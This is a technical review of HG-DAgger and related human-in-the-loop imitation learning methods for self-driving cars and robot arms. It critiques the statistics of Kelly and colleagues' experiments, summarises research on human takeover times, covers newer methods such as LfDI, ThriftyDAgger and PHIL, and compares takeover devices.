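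HG-DAgger's protection depends on the expert's vigilance and willingness to intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to a highly competent robot. If drivers behave the same way, they will intervene too little in the early rounds, when the novice is most dangerous. Kelly and colleagues added safeguards in their tests on a real car by simulating the obstacles and having a separate safety driver monitor the vehicle throughout.

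The finished policy drives without anyone to rescue it, so its safety depends on what it has learned. Careful supervision during training can leave gaps in what it learns. If the expert always takes the wheel when the car is 40 centimetres off centre, the recordings may contain no examples from 70 centimetres, where a gust of wind could later push the car. In a simulator, DAgger can let the novice drift that far and record the right response without putting anyone at risk. The collision and road-departure rates that Kelly and colleagues report come from tests of trained novices driving alone, so they are evidence about the safety of the finished policy, not of its training.

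## The original driving experiments

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with behavioral cloning and DAgger on one driving task, in a simulator and on a real car. They trained separate novices for the two settings, then let each novice drive without corrections and counted its mistakes.

### The task and how they scored it

The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without leaving the road. In training, Kelly and colleagues placed the stationary cars about 30 metres apart, varied the spacing randomly by up to 5 metres, and put each car in the left or right lane at random. The novice used the seven measurements described earlier to choose a steering angle and a speed.

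Such a road has about 33 stationary cars per kilometre. After the novice passes one, the next is in its lane about half the time, so the novice has to change lanes roughly 16 times per kilometre.

The two main scores are collisions and road departures per unit of distance driven, so a novice can't score better just by covering less road. A road departure occurs when the car's centre of mass leaves the road while the novice is in control. This definition is lenient, because almost half of the car can hang over the edge without it counting as a departure.

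### Equal labels, unequal effort

All three methods started from the same novice, which Kelly and colleagues trained by behavioral cloning on 10,000 expert labels. Each method then had five rounds to collect more labels, with a target of 2,000 per round. Behavioral cloning collected its labels from additional ordinary expert driving. Behavioral cloning and DAgger finished with 20,000 labels each, while HG-DAgger finished with fewer because its novice needed little help in the last round.

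These are small amounts of data. Kelly and colleagues don't report their sampling rate, but in the car tests 5,000 samples covered about a kilometre. At 4 to 5 metres per second, the starting speeds in one of their simulated tests, that is about 20 samples a second. If they recorded the training data at the same rate, the first 10,000 labels took about eight minutes of driving and each further 2,000 took less than two.

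However, HG-DAgger needs more driving to collect the same number of labels. DAgger records a label at every step, so 2,000 labels take 2,000 steps. If the HG-DAgger expert is in control for a tenth of the time, 2,000 labels take 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, and the expert has to watch closely throughout. Kelly and colleagues plot performance only against the number of labels, so their plots don't show this extra driving time. *SteerUMI* compares its own method with HG-DAgger more fairly by plotting scores against collection time as well as by round. The time for its own method includes attempts that produced no usable training data.

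### The test car

The real car, an MG-GS supplied by the carmaker SAIC, had a laser scanner and precise positioning. The road and the stationary cars were simulated. The expert could see them and sent commands to the car through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing.

During HG-DAgger training, the expert took control by turning the auxiliary wheel, which also began the correction. The expert gave control back by pressing a button, and so could hold the wheel still without accidentally handing the car back.

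Because the obstacles were simulated, Kelly and colleagues could let a poor novice collide with them without damaging anything. The novice also never had to detect a parked car with its sensors, so the tests show how well it steered a real vehicle when it already knew where the obstacles were.

### Learning curves in simulation

For the simulated tests, Kelly and colleagues used a bicycle model, a common simplification that treats a car as one front and one rear wheel joined by a rigid frame. They took its parameters, such as the distances from the centre of gravity to the axles, from the test car. They tested every novice on the same eight randomly chosen obstacle layouts with the same starting conditions.

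Kelly and colleagues plot each method's collision and road departure rates in separate graphs, from 10,000 to 20,000 labels. They give no table of the values, but the vertical axes run from 0 to about 6 events per kilometre. HG-DAgger's rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger's rates became unstable in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute to perceived lag in the steering.

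A person can label for many rounds of DAgger without controlling the vehicle and still produce a good novice, so late instability is not a general feature of the method. In the kart test by Ross and colleagues, where a person also did the labeling, the novice had full control from the second round on and still improved. They collected about 1,000 labels in each of 20 rounds, so the total was close to Kelly and colleagues' 20,000. The kart may have been easier to label than a car, because it moved at a fixed speed and its controller updated the steering only five times a second.

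If that theory is right, progress should be steady with an automated teacher, which can't perceive lag. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* reports such progress for DAgger on a robot arm, with success rising from 66.7% to 87.1%, 89.0% and 90.7% over three rounds. The last two gains may be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals include zero, but there is no sign of a decline. These results fit the lag hypothesis but give it little support, because the task is different and three rounds may be too few for instability to appear.

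Chance may also explain some of the instability in the driving curves. Kelly and colleagues don't report the length of the simulated test drives. If each was 200 metres, the eight drives total 1.6 kilometres, and one extra collision would raise the average by 0.6 per kilometre, a tenth of the plot's height. The error bars show standard deviations, presumably across the eight layouts. They don't show how much the result would vary between training runs, and Kelly and colleagues don't mention repeating the training.

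Longer tests in simulation could have reduced this uncertainty with little effort. A trained novice can drive in a simulator without a human, so it could have covered hundreds of kilometres on new layouts. Repeating the training would have taken more work, because a person would have had to supply new labels each time.

### Results on the car

Kelly and colleagues used five fixed obstacle layouts to test the novices trained on the real car. The table gives the totals for the first 5,000 samples from each method, with rates converted from per metre to per kilometre.

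| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Departures per km | Bhattacharyya distance to human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

HG-DAgger did best on every measure. Kelly and colleagues also plotted the cars' paths and judged that HG-DAgger's novice kept a safer distance from the edge of the road than DAgger's. The plots have a few gaps where the team had to stop because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

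#### What the steering distance measures

The last column compares how often the novice and a human driver used each steering angle. To calculate it, one sorts the angles into bins and finds the share of time that the human (p) and the novice (q) spent in each bin k. The overlap between the two distributions is

BC = Σₖ √(pₖ · qₖ)

where BC stands for Bhattacharyya coefficient. It is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the human and the novice never use the same bin. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln(BC), so identical distributions have a distance of 0 and less similar ones have larger distances.

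Suppose steering is divided into three bins, and the human steers left 20% of the time, straight 60% and right 20%, while the novice steers left 40%, straight 20% and right 40%. The overlap is √0.08 + √0.12 + √0.08 = 0.912, and the distance is 0.092. That is between the values for HG-DAgger and DAgger, although the novice goes straight only a third as often as the human. Different bins would give a different distance for the same driving, and Kelly and colleagues don't report which bins they used.

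The HG-DAgger paper describes HG-DAgger's steering as 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's, based on a distance of 0.0834 instead of 0.1057. The difference looks much smaller when the distances are converted back into overlaps, which are 0.89 for behavioral cloning, 0.90 for DAgger and 0.92 for HG-DAgger.

The measure also ignores when the car turns. If a human steers left and right equally often, a novice that always steers the opposite way has a distance of 0, even though it would hit parked cars in its lane. A low distance is therefore weak evidence of good driving. The measure is more useful for detecting habits like constant weaving, which change the overall mix of steering angles.

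### How much a kilometre of driving can show

The table doesn't list the distances, but dividing the counts by the rates gives them. Behavioral cloning's novice drove about 1,028 metres and DAgger's about 980. This doesn't work for HG-DAgger because its counts are zero, but its 5,000 samples probably also covered about a kilometre. At 4 to 5 metres per second, each method had about four minutes of testing.

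A count of zero in such a short test is weak evidence about the true rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is larger than 30.

The same reasoning works for distance. If collisions happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving one kilometre without a collision is e⁻ʳ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3. HG-DAgger's kilometre without collisions or road departures is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per kilometre for each. DAgger's observed rate for both was 1.02, well below that limit. A novice with DAgger's observed collision rate would drive a kilometre without a collision more than a third of the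 time.

If the HG-DAgger and DAgger novices were equally prone to mistakes and drove equally far, each of the two recorded events, one collision and one departure, would be as likely to happen to one novice as to the other. Both would then happen to DAgger's novice one time in four, so these counts are no basis for ranking the two methods.

The comparison with behavioral cloning is more informative. By the same argument, if the novices were equally likely to leave the road, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that all six departures came from the behavioral cloning novice. Its observed rate of 5.84 departures per kilometre is also above HG-DAgger's upper limit of 3. However, the 1-in-64 calculation treats the six departures as independent. A car that leaves the road, returns and leaves again at the same bend counts twice, and Kelly and colleagues don't say how the six were spread over the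 five layouts.

The car test gives fairly good evidence that HG-DAgger's novice stayed on the road better than the one trained by behavioral cloning, but almost no evidence that it drove better than DAgger's. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits statistical significance, and they treat the test mainly as a sign that the method deserves more evaluation on real vehicles.

A convincing test would have to be much longer. HG-DAgger would have had to drive about 3 kilometres without a collision to bring the upper limit on its collision rate down to DAgger's observed rate. But DAgger's rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single collision. If the true rates were 1 collision per kilometre for DAgger and 0.5 for HG-DAgger, each novice would need to drive nearly 50 kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

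### A weak version of DAgger

The simulated curves are the main evidence that HG-DAgger beats DAgger, and they depend on how well Kelly and colleagues set DAgger up. They tried only one schedule for β, which was still 0.44 in the fifth round. Ross and colleagues write that giving the expert control only in the first round "often performs best in practice". In their Mario test, DAgger learned slowly only with the schedule closest to the one Kelly and colleagues used.

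The schedule matters because DAgger is supposed to collect labels in the states that the novice reaches by itself. With β at 0.44, the novice drives for an average of 2.25 steps before the expert's action interrupts it. Its chance of driving the next 20 steps alone, about one second, is 8 in a million, so it probably never did so in all five rounds. The expert's steering kept pulling the car back, so DAgger's data would contain few of the large drifts that happen when the novice drives alone in a test. HG-DAgger's data did contain them, at least up to the point where the expert stepped in, because its novice drove alone until then.

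In their analysis of DAgger, Ross and colleagues bound the difference between the states visited by the mixed driver and those visited by the novice alone. The bound is uninformative unless β is at most 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a rollout. For a 50-second drive at 20 steps a second, 1/T is 0.001. Kelly and colleagues' schedule would have taken more than 40 rounds to reduce β to that value, and they stopped after five.

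Kelly and colleagues could have tested a schedule that dropped β to 0 after the first round. A lower β gives the novice more control, which is dangerous on a public road, but the experiments took place in a simulator and on a car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. If their hypothesis is right, DAgger might have done even worse with this schedule, because the driver would have had no feedback at all. The test would have shown whether DAgger's problem was the feedback or the schedule.

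If performance fluctuates in the later rounds, a user of DAgger would keep the novice that did best in validation. The instability still wastes labels, but comparing the final novices exaggerates how much it hurts DAgger. Kelly and colleagues don't say which round's DAgger novice they put on the car.

### The missing comparisons

Kelly and colleagues mention the obvious alternative of labeling after the run but didn't test it, although Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues had already used it to train their drone. If this version of DAgger had trained an equally good novice, HG-DAgger's advantages would have been convenience and safety during training.

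The comparison also left out robot-gated methods, although HG-DAgger builds directly on one, EnsembleDAgger, and shares two authors with it. HG-DAgger changes who controls the gate, how long the expert keeps control and which steps become data, and any of these changes could explain an improvement over DAgger. A robot gate that called the expert and then left them in control for several seconds would have kept the uninterrupted control but removed the human choice of when to start. Without such a test, we can't tell from the results whether the human gate itself caused any improvement.

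The behavioral-cloning baseline is fairer. It received the same number of labels as DAgger, all from an expert with full control, so its poor results can't be due to a smaller data set or to lag. Together with the kart test, in which extra expert laps didn't help, this result supports collecting corrections instead of more ordinary driving data. That conclusion is the best supported of any from these experiments, but it applies to several methods besides HG-DAgger.

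### Who were the experts?

Kelly and colleagues make claims about how people behave when they share control, but they report almost nothing about the people who drove. They don't give the number of experts, their driving experience, or whether the same person supplied the data for all three methods. If one person did, the order matters, because someone who drove first for behavioral cloning, then for DAgger and finally for HG-DAgger would have had the most practice by the end. If different people drove, the comparison might partly reflect which driver was better.

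The drivers may also have known which method the researchers hoped would perform better. It would be hard to hide which method was in use, since an expert can easily tell choosing to take control from having control switched at random, but recruiting drivers who didn't know the hypothesis would have helped.

Laskey and colleagues, whose work Kelly and colleagues cite, took more care with these problems in their robot-arm study. Their participants knew robotics but not the algorithms under test. Beforehand, each participant watched a trained robot do the task and practised both ways of giving feedback five times. After the initial demonstrations, the researchers varied the order of the two methods between participants so that practice would not favour either one. They then tested each trained policy from 30 new starting positions. The procedure took about two hours per person, so Kelly and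 colleagues could have run a similar study with several drivers, at least in their simulator.

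## Checking that a person can take over in time

Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where the expert can't react quickly to danger, but they don't say how quick the expert has to be. That depends on how quickly an error leads to damage in the task, so a team needs to know two intervals, both starting when the error begins. The reaction delay ends with the expert's first effective action, and the other interval ends when no action can prevent the damage.

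### Where the time goes

The reaction delay has four parts:

reaction delay = noticing + deciding + moving + system latency

Noticing lasts until the expert sees that something is wrong, which takes longer when the error is small. Deciding lasts until the expert concludes that the robot won't recover by itself. Moving is the time it takes to reach the controls and push them far enough to affect the robot. System latency is the delay the equipment adds, such as from a late camera image, a slow radio link or a sluggish motor. The parts can overlap, since a driver may grip the wheel while still deciding. Separating them still helps, because if an expert spends two seconds deciding whether the robot will recover, a faster control device won't shorten that time.

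A person who takes over quickly can still control the car poorly at first. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models drivers in the first seconds after a car hands over control. The simulated driver misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that approach fast, and acts only after a delay. In a test with 41 people, a version that kept re-estimating these weaknesses from each driver's behaviour predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than a version with fixed values. A driver's perception and speed of response therefore seem to change even within one takeover. HG-DAgger starts recording as soon as the expert has control, so its training data include any errors the expert makes in these first seconds.

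### Measured takeover times

Most measurements come from research on self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

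Average takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature gives 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The distributions are skewed by people who take much longer than the average, so a system designed around the mean will give many drivers too little time.

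Takeover times for these drivers are measured from an alarm and include the time they need to stop reading or watching a video, look up and work out what is happening. An HG-DAgger expert is already watching the road and doesn't need some of that time. But the expert gets no alarm and has to notice the error unprompted, which takes time that these measurements leave out.

Trained test drivers come closer, because their job is to watch. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from self-driving trials on Californian roads and found that Google's and Mercedes-Benz's drivers took over an average of about 0.83 seconds after an alert. This time is again measured from the alert, so it shows how fast attentive people can respond once they know they must, and is a lower limit for planning.

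The best match is an experiment without alarms. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had people in a driving simulator watch a car steer itself around a bend. In each 15-second trial, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little without any warning, and the participant had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. On average, the results followed a straight line (in seconds):

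time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

With 4.7 seconds available, for example, people took over after about 2.7 seconds and had 2.0 left. For each additional second available, they used 0.64 seconds and had 0.36 left. They responded later to slower failures, perhaps because a small error has to build up before people react to it.

About 61% of the variation in the time left came from differences between responses by the same person, and 35% from differences between people. A team can't solve the problem just by picking its fastest driver, since that driver will sometimes be slow too. Takeovers were slightly worse when participants also had to listen for and count certain letters. They had about 0.1 seconds less left at takeover and turned the wheel about 12% less for the same degree of urgency.

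Participants almost always kept the car on the road, but every trial contained a failure, so they could expect one within seconds. An HG-DAgger expert in a late round may watch the novice drive well for minutes before a failure, and will probably take over more slowly. Pulling the paddle also only began the correction, and the wheel reached its largest angle 0.64 seconds later on average.

### A time budget for a car and an arm

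As a hypothetical example, suppose a car travels at 4.5 metres per second, in the middle of the speed range in one of Kelly and colleagues' simulated tests, and the novice lets it point 10 degrees off course. The car then moves sideways at 4.5 × sin 10°, or about 0.8 metres per second.

The lanes are 3 metres wide, so a car that drifts 1.5 metres outward from the middle of an outer lane has its centre on the edge of the road. Two 1.5-metre-wide cars driving side by side in the middle of their lanes are also 1.5 metres apart. At this sideways speed, a car drifts that far in about 1.9 seconds.

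The expert can't wait that long, because the car keeps drifting while it turns back. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, it drifts another 20 × (1 − cos 10°), or 0.3 metres, before it runs parallel to the lane again, so the expert has to begin the turn by about 1.5 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other cases and adds the average response that Mole and colleagues' line would predict.

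| Speed and heading error | Sideways speed (m/s) | Time to drift 1.5 m (s) | Latest start of the turn (s) | Predicted average response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s, 5° | 0.39 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 m/s, 10° | 0.78 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 m/s, 15° | 1.16 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2.25 m/s, 10° | 0.39 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

At 10 degrees, an attentive driver has 0.6 seconds to spare on average, which has to cover system latency and slow responses. At 15 degrees only 0.2 seconds remain, which is too little to rely on. In a real car the expert has somewhat more time, because the novice takes a while to turn the car 15 degrees off course and the expert can see it happening. The line may also not hold for such short times.

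Halving the speed doubles the time available at 10 degrees, but if people use the extra time as they did in the simulator, the spare time grows only from 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, a heading error of just 1.5 degrees produces the same sideways drift as 10 degrees does here.

Control steps are a convenient unit of time for a robot arm. Suppose software controls the arm 20 times a second, and the gripper moves at 10 centimetres per second. If the gripper veers towards a glass 5 centimetres away, it hits the glass after half a second, or 10 steps. An expert with a one-second delay acts 10 steps too late. At 2 centimetres per second, the gripper takes 50 steps to reach the glass, so the same expert acts 30 steps before the collision.

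Action chunks can use up some of this time. If the policy executes 10 actions from each chunk and the software finishes them before handing over control, the expert may lose up to another half second. The software should drop the remaining actions as soon as the expert takes over.

Many robot arm errors don't have to be corrected quickly. If the gripper closes next to a cup instead of around it, the expert can reopen the gripper and try again a minute later. A late takeover is not dangerous in such cases, but it still affects what the novice learns.

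### What late takeovers do to training

In the humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues, HG-DAgger's average reward was about a fifth lower with long delays than with short ones. Early terminations roughly tripled, from 2.14 to 6.69 on the researchers' scale. As in the worked rollout, late corrections contain few examples of correcting a small error.

The scripted expert in this test took over when the total difference between the novice's actions and its own over a recent window passed a threshold, rather than after a fixed delay. A higher threshold made it take over later but also made it more tolerant of mistakes, so a team can't use the results to work out how much reward it loses per tenth of a second of delay. Zhu and colleagues note that with more takeovers, all the methods they tested come close to the expert's performance on this task. Late takeovers may therefore mainly increase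 the amount of data a novice needs.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the novice's driving before each takeover, which HG-DAgger discards. It works as follows.

1. After a takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a four-point scale. A 1 means that the novice had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within about 10 steps, and a 3 that only immediate action could save it. A 4 means that the takeover came too late.
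2. The software compares short stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover and another did not, and the expert was at least as tolerant during the first, then the first must contain more error.
3. From many such pairs, a network learns a cost for each action in each state. To keep these costs realistic, training also adds random noise to expert actions and teaches the network that the cost equals the size of the noise.
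4. The novice then trains to imitate the expert where expert actions exist and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues ran a test with human experts on three simulated driving tasks. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Progress, HG-DAgger | Progress, LfDI | Ended early, HG-DAgger | Ended early, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
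| Highway | 510 distance units | 928 distance units | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 61% completed | 72% completed | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 52.0% completed | 51.3% completed | 45% | 40% |

LfDI's gain on the highway is large, but part of it comes from also learning from unsupervised drives, which HG-DAgger can't use. Without those drives, LfDI still covered 833 units and ended early half the time, so most of the advantage remains. The experts' own ratings also matter, since the distance fell to 706 when the researchers replaced them with the level of lateness they had asked for.

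At the intersection, LfDI completed no more left turns than HG-DAgger, though slightly fewer of its drives ended early. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator limits any method there, because other cars crash into each other and block the road. A better novice can avoid joining the pile-up but can't get past it.

The experts in these tests probably took over later than they otherwise would have, because the researchers asked them to tolerate larger errors as training went on, to imitate growing trust. A team whose experts try to take over quickly should expect a smaller benefit from LfDI. Researchers working on driving have also tried to repair late corrections by moving them earlier in the log.

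### Why people wait

Zhu and colleagues' experts sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. This is partly reasonable, since people can also take over too early, as in Zhao and colleagues' drawer task. But an expert who waits is relying on a guess about how good the novice is, and the risk of waiting changes as the novice improves.

There is little evidence from real roads that trust causes growing delays, though it is the usual explanation. Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times rose with the miles their company's cars had driven, and attribute this to trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation. They also found that drivers took control voluntarily more often in months when the system had failed more often, with a correlation of 0.73. Distrust could explain this, but difficult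 roads could also cause both the failures and the voluntary takeovers.

Experience affects both when people step in and how much they help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Each person could intervene once in each of four scenarios by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The 11 beginners intervened earliest. The 11 people with some experience and the 5 with a lot waited longer, to give the robot time to resolve the problem on its own.

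In this task, the experienced group, who waited longer before intervening, did better than the beginners. After their interventions, the robot explored more of the tunnels than it did alone, whereas the beginners' interventions made no significant difference. In one scenario, the robot did better without any help. The experienced group also pointed the robot away from trouble more reliably, so their advantage may come from better corrections rather than from waiting.

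Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Of the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, beginners averaged 7.0, the most experienced 6.8 and those in between 4.2. A team should therefore measure how well its experts intervene rather than rely on their own ratings.

These findings should be applied to cars with caution. The tunnel robot mostly got stuck, which wasted time but did no damage, so waiting to intervene carried little risk. An experienced operator who has learned to wait with a slow robot may have to unlearn that habit in a car.

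#### Watching several robots

An expert who supervises several robots may not be looking when one of them makes a mistake. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ten people who each supervised three simulated arms that had to thread a ring onto a peg. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three arms and decided when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, a robot called for help when its situation was unfamiliar or it estimated a low chance of success, and the participants played a card-matching game between calls.

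In 350 time steps, the three robots together completed the task 5.1 times on average with HG-DAgger and 9.2 times with ThriftyDAgger, even though participants gave the robots their full attention under HG-DAgger. The limit was that participants could control only one robot at a time. Under HG-DAgger, they spent an average of 198 steps doing so, while the other two robots carried on largely unsupervised. Under ThriftyDAgger, robots that needed help stopped and waited until the participant was free.

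In two older robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot also called for help but reached only 3.0 and 5.1 completions, so a team can't expect every robot gate to bring a gain.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a single robot with each method. The ThriftyDAgger novice succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided tests and the HG-DAgger novice in 57. But ThriftyDAgger kept the human in control for longer and collected about twice as many human actions per successful run, so the result doesn't show that the robot chose better moments for intervention than the person did.

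The study is old and small, and it used simulated robots, but the problem it demonstrates follows from simple arithmetic. If the expert has to control one robot for a fifth of the time, three robots will take up three fifths of the expert's time, and more than one will often need correction at once. HG-DAgger therefore suits setups with one expert per robot, unless the robots can safely wait for help.

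### Previewing the planned motion

Current policies plan a chunk of actions in advance, so the expert doesn't have to wait for an error. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a system that shows the expert the plan through a headset. The headset draws the gripper's path in the real workspace as two lines of coloured points, one for each fingertip. The lines show where the gripper will go, how it will turn and when it will close.

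The policy controls the arm at 20 steps a second. Every 10 steps it plans the next 30, so the operator sees up to 1.5 seconds ahead. This preview can make up for a typical reaction delay, but only the first half second of each plan is certain to happen, because the policy then makes a new one. The planned path also can't show some problems, such as a weak grip.

The operator takes over by holding a trigger on a hand controller. The policy keeps planning in the meantime, and the operator lets go once the displayed plan looks right.

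#### What PHIL learns from a takeover

PHIL also changes the training by pairing each plan that the operator rejected (A⁻) with the 30 actions that the robot carried out from the same moment (A⁺). A three-second takeover that begins just as the policy makes a plan includes six plans. The operator accepts the last one by letting go, so the takeover yields five pairs.

Let ℓ(A) be the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a chunk A, which is low if the policy would readily produce that chunk. For each pair, training minimizes

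−log σ(β · [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The result is small when the policy finds the correction much more natural than its own rejected plan. PHIL adds this to ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations. HG-DAgger would learn only to imitate A⁺ and would ignore A⁻.

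#### Does earlier takeover help?

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four real tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each method had five rollouts with corrections. Average success was 44.0% with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. With a pretrained VLA policy on three of the tasks, average success was 57.8% with HG-DAgger and 76.9% with PHIL.

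These comparisons change two things at once. HG-DAgger's operators worked without the preview, and its training used imitation alone. The researchers so also tested the combinations of these two factors separately, with the fewest original demonstrations. The table gives success rates from 25 runs per task. "Mixed" data combine two rollouts with the preview and three without.

| Training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
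|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after demonstrations | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
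| PHIL | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With imitation, the preview helped with the lemon, hurt slightly with the towel and raised the average by only 3 points, which could easily be chance in 100 runs. With PHIL's training, it helped on every task. The main reported gain therefore depends on combining the preview with PHIL's training, and a team that keeps HG-DAgger's training can't expect it just from adding a headset.

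Plain imitation on the mixed data averaged 52%, almost the same as PHIL at its best, perhaps because the novice needs examples of both avoiding mistakes and recovering from them. PHIL trained on the same data did worse than the policy that had received no corrections. With five rollouts per data set, a few lucky or unlucky recordings could have a large effect, so these results need repeating before anyone relies on the exact mixture.

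Previews did have one clear benefit with ordinary imitation, which was to reduce unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing was wrong. In 120 successful runs for each type of data, policies that had learned from corrections without the preview made 214 such movements, while those that had learned from corrections with it made 21. The proportion of correction data was similar in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what the corrections contained. An operator who steps in before a mistake has nothing to undo, so the novice doesn't learn to make recovery movements when they aren't needed.

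### A test to run before training

A team can find out in an afternoon whether its experts are fast enough.

1. **Find the deadline.** List the failures that the expert can't undo, such as a collision or a broken part. For each, work out how long after the start of the error a correction still prevents it, at the robot's real speed. The car above had 1.5 seconds at 10 degrees off course. A simulator or a soft dummy obstacle allows the team to check the calculation.
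2. **Measure the delay.** Have a script drive the robot well and introduce errors at random moments, with nothing nearby that it could damage. Record the time from the start of each error until the robot visibly responds to the expert, so that the result includes system latency. Leave long stretches without errors, because people who expect one every few seconds react too well.
3. **Compare the slow responses with the deadline.** The average is misleading, since a single late takeover can wreck the robot. If an expert catches 60 errors in a row in time, the 3/n rule from Eypasch and colleagues puts the upper limit for the rate of late takeovers at about 5%. If that is still too high for the damage at stake, the team needs more trials or a longer deadline.
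4. **Change the set-up if the expert is too slow.** Slowing the robot down is the simplest option, but the team should then measure the delay again, because people tend to use much of the extra time. A preview helps if most of the delay is in noticing. If the expert notices errors but waits, a clear rule for when to step in will help more.
5. **Choose another method if nothing else works.** The team can replace real obstacles with simulated ones, as Kelly and colleagues did, or let the robot drive in a simulator and label the recordings afterwards. If the robot can stop safely, it can call for help and wait. Some arms can also return to an earlier position, so that a late expert gets a second chance.

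The test needs repeating in later rounds, with the current novice driving between the scripted errors. An expert who passed when the novice drove badly may stop watching closely once it drives well.

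## Choosing the takeover device

Reaching for the controls is part of the reaction delay, so the choice of device affects how late a takeover begins. It also affects the training data, because the novice learns from whatever the device sends to the robot. For a car, a steering wheel and pedals are the obvious choice. A robot arm is harder to control because its gripper has six degrees of freedom, three for movement and three for rotation. Opening and closing the gripper takes another command, and a robot hand with separate fingers can add 20 or more degrees of freedom.

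### What each device commands

A device can command the gripper's velocity, its pose (where it is and which way it points) or the angles of the arm's joints. An absolute pose command specifies a fixed place in the workspace, while a relative one specifies a movement from an earlier pose.

The cheapest device is a keyboard. In *ROBOTURK*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) set one up so that each key moved or turned the gripper by a fixed amount in one direction. To move diagonally, an operator has to alternate between keys, so the recorded path looks like a staircase. Any spare key can switch control between the policy and the operator.

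A 3D mouse, often called a SpaceMouse after a common model, is a knob on a small base. The operator pushes, lifts or twists it, and the gripper moves faster the further the knob is from its resting position. When the operator lets go, the knob springs back and the gripper stops. Taking over usually requires a separate switch. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a foot pedal that changes who has control and marks each recorded step as the policy's or the operator's.

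A VR controller tracks the operator's hand. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) use one to send relative pose commands. Pressing a button stores the controller's current pose, and the gripper then copies each movement from that starting point. Releasing the button stops the robot, so the operator can move their hand back to a comfortable position and press again, like lifting a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. A smartphone with motion tracking can work the same way.

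A leader arm is a small arm with the same arrangement of joints as the robot. The operator moves it by hand, and the robot copies its joint angles. A leader arm without motors stays where the operator left it while the policy moves the robot, so their joint angles usually differ at the next takeover.

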